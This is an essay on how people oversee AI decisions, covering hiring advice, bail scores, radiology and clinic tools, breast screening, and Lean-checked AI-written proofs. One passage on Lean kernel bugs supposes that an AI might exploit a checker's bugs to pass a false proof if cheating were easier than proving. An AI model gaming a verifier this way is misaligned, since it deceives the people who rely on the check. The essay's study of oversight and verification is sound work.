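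An American experiment found that people followed biased advice far more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how 528 participants screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports that with biased advice they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time, and that even people who thought the recommendations were poor remained susceptible. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why one found 55% and the other 90%. Perhaps the Americans had little reason to prefer either candidate, so they followed the recommendation, whereas the European professionals had strong views about income, education and interviews.

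### A judge who did better than the score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes, and a fixed formula converts the score into a recommendation. The trial randomly determined whether the judge saw this recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 948 cases in which the judge saw it and 943 in which the judge did not.

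As in other research on bail, nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision, but randomisation solves part of this problem. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, *N* is the unknown number in each group who would behave well if released, and random assignment makes it about the same in both. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 600 behave well and 100 do not. The errors are these 100 plus the *N* − 600 people who had to post bail needlessly, a total of *N* − 500. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 615 behave well and 105 do not, so the errors total 105 + (*N* − 615), or *N* − 510. The score has therefore prevented about ten errors, whatever *N* is.

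In the real trial, showing the judge the recommendation did not change the error rate. It raised agreement with the recommendation slightly, from about 70% to 75.5%. When shown a recommendation for cash bail, the judge still released nearly half of the people without it (162 of 335). The judge overruled the formula much less often when it recommended release, demanding bail in only 70 of 613 cases.

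These overrides seem to have been justified on the whole. Following the formula automatically would have led to more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring bail from more people unnecessarily. A language model tried in the judge's place also did worse. The method gives only a range of possible error rates for the machines alone, but the range was narrow enough to show that the formula was significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

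The result differs from the average finding that formulas predict better than experts, and it comes from interim data in one county. The comparison also treats needless bail and a mistaken release as equally bad, so someone who worried much more about new crimes might prefer the harsher formula. Still, the judge had real as well as formal authority and used it with some skill. The trial does not support showing judges the score, because the judge did just as well without it.

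### Radiologists who overruled the machine and were right

The most impressive figures come from radiology. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that radiologists with access to an AI tool agreed with it in 97.8% of cases. Specialists reviewed all the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them.

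That means about 715 disagreements. The radiologist was right in about 634 of them and the machine in about 81. Compared with using the machine alone, the radiologists removed nearly eight errors for each one they added. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that at an earlier conference the researchers put the tool's share of correct answers in these disagreements at 23% instead of 11.3%. On either figure, the radiologists were right much more often than the tool.

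The study does not give a catch rate, however, because the specialists reviewed only disagreements. When both the tool and the radiologist missed a clot, nobody counted the error. The radiologists caught every one of the tool's mistakes if none of the roughly 31,800 agreements were shared errors, but only about half if 2% were.

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* says that radiologists in the study "overrode" the tool. The published percentages imply that in about three-quarters of the disagreements, the radiologist reported a clot that the tool had not flagged. A radiologist can find such a clot by reading the scan as usual, without deciding to reject the tool's answer. These cases are good evidence of radiologists' skill but weaker evidence that they can resist a confident wrong answer.

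False alarms test that ability more directly. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI services that looked for bleeding inside the skull raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds. Radiologists who could see the services' output raised 4 false alarms and missed 12 bleeds, so they must have rejected at least 289 of the false alarms and found at least 33 of the bleeds the services had missed.

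*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports a study of children with brittle bones in which a majority of seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and was right in 76 of them. A majority of seven is a better judge than one tired radiologist, so a hospital should not expect a single reviewer to do as well.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* examined 1,143 cases in which other radiologists were free to consult an AI tool. The radiologists found 37 fractures that the tool had missed but missed 57 that it had found. They were right in 93.4% of cases and the tool in 94.1%. They raised fewer false alarms than the tool, which may matter more to some hospitals than the difference in missed fractures.

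Reviewers' behaviour also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for lung clots as a health system introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year of use, and 12% by the second. They may have learned which alarms to trust, or they may have stopped checking, and the data don't show which. A hospital would need to know before treating rising agreement as a sign of success.

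Even after years of using the tool, some radiologists rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others rejected almost none. Radiologists who rarely opened the tool's alerts and those who opened them most often both agreed with 81% of its positive findings, while those in between agreed with 91%. Someone who ignores the tool can therefore disagree with it as often as someone who examines its output closely.

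Most trials of algorithmic assistance are poorly designed to detect how people adapt to repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, and only 51 dealt with this. The rest may describe how a doctor uses a tool that is new to her.

### Language models and explanations

In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists diagnosed 500 cases with and without advice from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. They changed 128 diagnoses after seeing the advice, 104 correctly and 24 wrongly. The number of correct diagnoses rose from at most 386 to 466, but the wrong changes accounted for 24 of the 34 final errors.

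Doctors can also do well when some of the advice is deliberately wrong. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 simulated lung cases with a conversational AI. The researchers planted wrong suggestions, more of them in some blocks of cases than in others. The doctors were right 97.5% of the time when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable. They had up to 90 seconds with the patient's history, test results and imaging features before they saw any advice, and then chose among three diagnoses. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had only a short recording and a few facts about the patient.

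Designers often hope that an explanation will help people spot bad advice. Chu and colleagues tested four explanation formats with doctors: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and text with the key evidence highlighted. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did affect how long the doctors took, how hard the task felt and how much they trusted the system. They trusted highlighted text most. The experiment cannot show whether explaining helps at all, because every group received an explanation and everyone was right more than 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

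The hiring and lending experiment is more discouraging. The generic model's explanation openly counted being a man in an applicant's favor and being a woman against them. Reviewers could see the problem without technical knowledge, but the advice still shifted choices against women. An explanation can show why a machine reached its answer, but the reviewer also has to be willing and able to act on it.

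Showing the machine's confidence might help more, if the figure is low when the machine is likely to be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues recommend such indicators but did not test them. Their participants had only a general claim of 96% accuracy, which was false by the time they most needed it. Such a claim may do harm by discouraging people from trusting their own judgement.

### When review works

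The reviewer's unaided skill matters most, because someone who could not do the task alone can rarely tell when the AI has done it badly. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI and junior doctors in 33%. A hospital that always had to side with either the doctors or the AI should therefore have chosen the AI, even over its consultants.

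Some errors are also much easier to see than others. A false alarm directs the radiologist to a particular spot, where she may see at once that nothing is wrong, whereas a missed bleed could be anywhere on the scan. But even a false alarm is not always obvious. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a trial in which readers quickly dismissed most of the software's false alarms, but some of the patients whose flags they dismissed later turned out to have cancer. The researchers knew of only a few clear mistakes by readers, so a second look at the image would not have settled the other cases.

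Rare errors give reviewers little practice. The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues came to read about ten lung scans a month each. At Northwell, radiologists caught the tool making errors in about 2% of scans. If the tool in the Goldsmith-Pinkham study had erred at that rate, each radiologist would have seen about one error every five months. Frequent errors keep people alert, but they also lead them to ignore the machine. Even frequent errors can go unnoticed, as in the heart-sound experiment, where most participants did not notice that the machine was wrong half the time.

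Checking takes time as well. One study covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that a false alarm about bleeding in the brain added 74 seconds to the median time a radiologist spent on a scan, and a missed bleed added 65 seconds. If an employer buys such a tool to speed up the work and sets quotas to match, reviewers lose the time they need when the tool fails.

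A reviewer is much better able to catch a machine's mistakes if she has information that the machine lacks. The Dane County judge could consider more than age and criminal history, which may be why the judge did better than the formula, although the trial did not test this. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had almost no information except the recording that the AI had supposedly analysed. In an ordinary clinic they could have examined the patient, asked about symptoms or ordered an ultrasound.

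## Does it work better if the machine checks the person?

"Verify, don't decide" is advice to have the person answer first and the machine check afterwards, so that the machine cannot influence her first look. This does not guarantee better decisions, since some participants in the heart-sound experiment judged first and still gave up correct answers. Field studies of machine checks have found better medical notes and more detected cancers, but so far no clear improvement in how patients fare.

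### Who settles a disagreement?

Suppose a radiologist records that she sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram, but the software rates it as highly suspicious. In a machine check, an alert marks the region, and she either changes her answer or dismisses the alert. She still decides the case alone, including whether her first reading was a mistake.

In independent judging, the radiologist never sees the software's answer. If the two agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second radiologist reads the images without seeing either answer, and her verdict is final. Nobody has to admit an error or work out whether to trust the software. The hospital pays for the second radiologist's time, and the first loses her final authority, since a colleague who reaches the same answer as the software overrules her. Even so, at least one person reaches each final result unaided.

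### The hybrid confirmation tree

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this form of independent judging the *hybrid confirmation tree*. It compares the tree with AI advice, where one person sees the machine's answer before deciding, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. Nobody made decisions using the tree. Instead, the study formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI, and counted how often the tree would have produced the right answer.

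The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a tie-breaker in roughly 20–49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from the extra human labour. A fairer comparison would also give the advised person a colleague to consult.

Two formulas show where the difference comes from. Let *p* be a person's accuracy and *a* the machine's. When the machine contradicts her, she adopts its answer at a rate *h* if it is right and *f* if it is wrong. The tree's accuracy is

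*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*,

and the accuracy of a person with advice is

*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*ah*.

In each formula, the first term covers cases where the person and the machine are both right from the start, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the machine is right. The formulas assume that errors are independent, that the tie-breaker is as accurate as the first person, and that nobody abandons an answer that matches the machine's.

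In the ten datasets, people took the machine's advice in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. The table applies these rates to 100 cases from the earlier example, in which a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a diagnostic tool in 90%. Its last column replaces the assumption of independent errors with the tie-breakers' actual performance, which was 71% when the machine was right and 47% when it was wrong.

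| Who is right at first | Cases | Right with advice | Right with tree, independent errors | Right with tree, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Only the machine | 18 | 6.12 | 14.40 | 12.78 |
| Only the person | 8 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 3.76 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84.52 | 92.80 | 88.54 |

If errors are independent, the tree is right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the machine alone. With the observed rates, the tree's accuracy falls to about 88.5%, which is better than advice (84.5%) but worse than the machine alone. If a hospital with such a machine cares only about accuracy, it should follow the machine. The tree suits a hospital that wants a person behind every decision and is willing to lose a percentage point or two of accuracy for it.

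### People and machines err on the same cases

The tie-breaker's accuracy drops to 47% because some cases are hard for everyone. Both the software and most dermatologists may miss a melanoma that looks like a harmless mole. If the first dermatologist catches it, most of her colleagues would probably have missed it, so the tie-breaker is likely to side with the software. When a person correctly contradicts the machine, the tie-breaker therefore sides against her slightly more often than with her.

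Shared errors also mean that the first person and the machine agree on a wrong answer more often, and when they agree, no second person looks at the case. If they were both wrong in 5 of the 100 cases instead of 2, the observed rates would give the tree 88.0% and advice 84.1%. The comparison hardly changes, but more mistakes go through with no disagreement to prompt a review.

The tree is worse than advice at catching the machine's mistakes. When the AI was right, the tree was right 10.4 points more often than people with advice, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 points less often. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An institution mainly worried about its machine breaking down or making rare but disastrous errors should hesitate to adopt the tree based on its average accuracy.

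The tree's advantage over advice depends heavily on who breaks the ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of people, the least accurate third did 17 points better in the tree than with advice. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, people at every level of accuracy did slightly worse in the tree than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read first and reserve its best diagnosticians for the disagreements.

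The tree also depends on people being able to do the task. Unaided people could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%), and on that task some forms of AI advice with explanations did better than the tree. The tree was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 tests.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a machine check called AI Consult on thousands of patients. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. As the officer fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads it. The officer sees a green tick, a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She may keep her decision even after a red alert.

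Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. The check now runs whenever the officer finishes a section of the record. A machine check has to come after the person has decided but before she has acted.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri referred a child to a specialist after the tool checked her work. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and Njeri says that without the check she would have sent the child home.

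*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. These error rates are based on written records, though, and patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling no better eight days later. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

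A later trial at Penda measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. The tool may have helped patients a little, but failures were too rare for the trial to detect a small benefit. GPT-4o is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a check built today should give better advice.

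A study in Nigeria suggests how notes might improve without much benefit to patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics draft a plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and then revise the plan. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the feedback helped them provide better care. But the physicians, who had found errors in 64% of the original plans, saw little or no improvement in the revised ones.

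Academic doctors who judged 59 of the cases from the written notes did prefer the revised plans. One explanation is that the notes leave out much of what a physician learns by meeting the patient. The model also depends on those notes, so it cannot correct for a symptom the health worker never asked about. But when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, the improved feedback closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Another possible explanation is that the academics were right. They differed from the physicians mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where they may have known more about the long-term risks.

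The health workers did not filter the advice well either. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that moved their decisions closer to the physician's. They had committed to a plan before seeing the feedback and had been warned that it might be wrong, yet they had the same trouble telling good advice from bad as people who see the machine's answer first.

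### Breast cancer screening

Breast screening has long used machine checks. According to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, older computer-aided detection software did well in experiments, but in practice it led to more recalls and biopsies without finding more cancers.

Newer software has done better. In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a group discusses any that either of them finds suspicious. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software included a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious.

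Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077. Of those 1,077 women, 541 had to return for more tests and 204 had cancer. Those 204 cancers were 12% of the 1,679 found in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have spotted some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study does not report how many of those women later developed cancer.

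After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they did not recall more women. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because radiologists chose when to use the software. Staff of Vara, the company that makes it, took part in the research. Besides providing the safety net, the software labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" before anyone read them, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from the safety net alone.

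The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial tested both sorting and advice rather than a pure machine check. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and that screening with it found 29% more cancers.

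Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cases). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result shows that screening with AI was not substantially worse on this measure, and it took far less of radiologists' time. AI-supported screening also caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without AI, with the same rate of false alarms.

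*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), another German study, tested independent judging. Two radiologists and the software each read the mammograms of 15,356 women, and the radiologists did not see the software's results until the group discussion. Any one of the three could send a case to that discussion, whereas in the confirmation tree a second person has to agree with the software before its answer can prevail.

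The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the software found 10 more. Adding the software meant that the group had to discuss 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, and 149 more women had to return for tests. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly, so treating some of them may have done more harm than good. The software gave no alert for 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four "triple-negative" tumours, an aggressive type. The radiologists and the software missed different cancers, which is what makes independent judging useful. The study did not count cancers that all three missed.

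Independent judging could also save work if software replaced one of the two radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with Google's software on past British mammograms, and found 32% less reading time and 17.7% more detected cancers. But when the researchers ran the software on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the alert threshold. The confirmation tree has been tested only on past data, so it could have similar problems in practice.

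### Tennis umpires and the fear of correction

A check can change people's decisions before it corrects any of them. Professional tennis introduced one in 2006, when it began letting players challenge umpires' calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs the ball's path with an average error of 3.6 mm and, unlike the medical checks, its verdict overrides the human's. Hawk-Eye had already been recording matches before then, so *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could compare umpires' accuracy before and after the change.

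Umpires made 8% fewer mistakes on balls that landed within 100 mm of the line. But on balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, their error rate rose by about a third, from about 25% to about 34%, as they began calling more of the closest balls in. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) notes that the extra mistakes were most noticeable on close serves.

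The likely reason is that wrongly calling a ball out is more embarrassing to correct than wrongly calling it in. A wrong out call stops play, and even a successful challenge cannot restore the rally, so the umpire has to replay the point or award it to the challenger, often in front of angry players and spectators. If he wrongly calls a ball in, a challenge can simply end the point. Almog and colleagues estimate that after the change, umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out.

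The same could happen in medicine. PRAIM's safety net could alert a radiologist to a possible missed cancer, but not to an unnecessary recall. A radiologist who disliked the alerts could avoid them by calling more mammograms suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues found no increase in recalls, so this does not seem to have happened on a large scale. But a hospital that introduces a one-sided check should count both kinds of error, including in cases where no alert appeared.

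### Alerts that people ignore

A machine check is useful only if people act on its alerts, and people who make fewer mistakes have less reason to, because a larger share of their alerts are false alarms. Suppose a clinician makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She gets 170 alerts, of which 80 (47%) are justified. If only 20 of her decisions are wrong, she gets 114 alerts, of which 16 (14%) are justified. After enough false alarms, she may start dismissing alerts unread, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

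Penda ran into this problem in early tests, when red alerts appeared too often for details missing from a patient's history. The alerts had some merit, but officers would have had to change the way they worked too much to record all those details, so Penda made the check more lenient.

Even then, officers often ignored red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. It also ran the software in the background for officers without access, to estimate what their share would have been. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda then coached the officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and told each officer how her rate compared with her peers'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was only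 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% after the campaign began. Penda had also made the software faster, so the campaign may not explain all of the improvement.

The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases, so in many cases where officers followed part of the advice, they should apparently have followed more.

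Wang and Baiocchi propose testing whether alert fatigue sets in over time by measuring the "habituation effect", the difference in results between people who have had a tool all along and people using it for the first time. This requires starting different clinicians at different times. A simple comparison of clinicians with and without the tool may hide an initial improvement followed by a decline.

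### Silence and obedience

A check does nothing about the errors it fails to flag, and it may make them worse if people take the absence of an alert for approval. Penda's officers used to wait in case an alert was still coming, so the designers added the green tick to show that the software had found no problem. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the final light for treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Errors were less common under green, but an officer who took it to mean "correct" would often have been wrong. These figures are rough because the physicians did not always agree on what counted as an error.

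In PRAIM, the "normal" label gave radiologists a similar reason to relax. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the label and 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified. They still found 20 cancers in the mammograms labeled normal. Nobody knows how many more they would have found if they had read those mammograms as slowly as the unclassified ones.

People can also obey a check too readily. By the end of Penda's campaign, about a tenth of the officers with the tool left no visits in red. They may have agreed with every alert, but they may also have complied because they knew their managers were counting the red visits. An officer can also clear some alerts by changing the record without changing the patient's treatment, because the software reads only the record.

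An officer who always follows the machine's alerts has only formal authority over the cases it flags. Patients may benefit from this, since most of Penda's red alerts were sound and officers would probably have done better to follow more of them. But experts judged 42 of the 1,000 alerts in the trial to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and an officer who follows every alert will not stop those. A clinic whose staff rarely reject an alert should therefore test the software as strictly as if it made the decisions itself.

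## When can an answer be checked without trusting its source?

A clinician who receives an alert has to judge whether the software is right, and people often judge this badly. That judgement is unnecessary when an answer comes with a certificate, meaning evidence that can be checked to confirm the answer is correct.

Someone who wants to split 8,633 into two smaller factors can try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and will succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. If somebody else says that 8,633 is 89 × 97, a single multiplication confirms it. The gap between the work of finding the factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

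Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, regardless of who found them or how. If a liar or a faulty AI offers a wrong pair, the product will not match the original number. A certificate like this lets people trust the method of checking, which can be much simpler than the system or person that produced the answer.

Mathematical proofs can work in the same way if the author writes out every step. In a *formal proof*, each step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier step by a fixed rule. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, one can write 2 + 2 as 2 + (1 + 1), regroup it as (2 + 1) + 1, and replace 2 + 1 with 3. That leaves 3 + 1, which is the definition of 4. A program can confirm these steps by checking each one against the rules, with no information about the proof's overall strategy.

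Formal proofs of interesting theorems need so many steps that people used to spend years on a single one. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, at 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

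### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. At 1,000 lines an hour, a full-time reader would need more than eight years to read it. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day.

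A proof written in Lean can be checked without trusting its source because a small program, the *kernel*, checks every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) advises users to also export their proofs and run them through checkers written by other people, in the hope that no two programs share the same bug. An error by the AI that wrote the proof does no harm as long as the checkers work.

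The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for accepting the proof. Experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check on his university's computers and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled. An independent checker also accepted all nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result depends.

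Checking a large proof takes far fewer resources than finding it, but it can still require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes an attempt to compile the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic, the proof's author, lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check was not fully independent because it relied on the author's equipment.

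People can also know that a theorem is true long before they understand why. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of the Riemann proof with only about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks. But Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove.

### What people still had to judge

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement is the right one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. In this version, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

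That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the checker is broken. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is worse, because a valid proof of it would pass every test. A similar confusion is already possible. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard that the paper came with checked code might easily assume so.

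The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the new proof.

Statements also depend on definitions. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which human experts had already defined in Mathlib. An AI company recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

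An author could also cheat by adding the desired conclusion, or something close to it, as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses, and Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard ones. Mathematicians still have to accept those three, since every proof relies on some assumptions.

Finally, the checker itself may be faulty. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number, you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. The disproof was invalid, but it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of an independent checker called nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traced the failure to two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

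In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the kernel had passed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Almost immediately afterwards, an OpenAI researcher used AI to look for more bugs in the kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one he found. This does not fully answer Paulson, because nobody had relied on a proof that used these bugs. But an AI might exploit such bugs if it found cheating easier than proving, and a second checker would have stopped it.

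Lean now also includes a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. As de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that the software used to build and run con-leche has no relevant bugs. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, and had also helped to write the Riemann proof that con-leche accepted. The result does not rest on Claude's work alone, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and checkers written by other people also accepted the Riemann proof.

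People therefore had to judge one statement, its definitions, three axioms and a handful of programs instead of 17 million lines. They had real authority over whether to accept the theorem, although none of them had read the proof.

### Certificates for machines in the physical world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar approach, called Guaranteed Safe AI, for AI systems that act in the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes its three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would check a proof that, if the model is right, the pump's software meets this requirement.

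Such proofs may again be easier to check than to find. A common certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. If the function keeps falling until the system reaches its resting point, the system must settle there, whatever route it takes. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a simple program can check that it falls.

The British research agency ARIA funds a programme based on these ideas called Safeguarded AI. ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the work because general models were improving faster than expected (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the original hope was for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but that this had become less likely to happen in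 time. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs, and will apply them first to cybersecurity.

Software is a sensible place to start because its behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a patient's. An earlier American military project put formally verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by testers. Even with software, someone has to connect the proof to the product. The Lean project's website describes how Amazon's cloud business proves security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for access permissions, and then tests whether the production code behaves like the model. The proof covers every case, but only for the model, so applying it to the code customers use depends on the tests.

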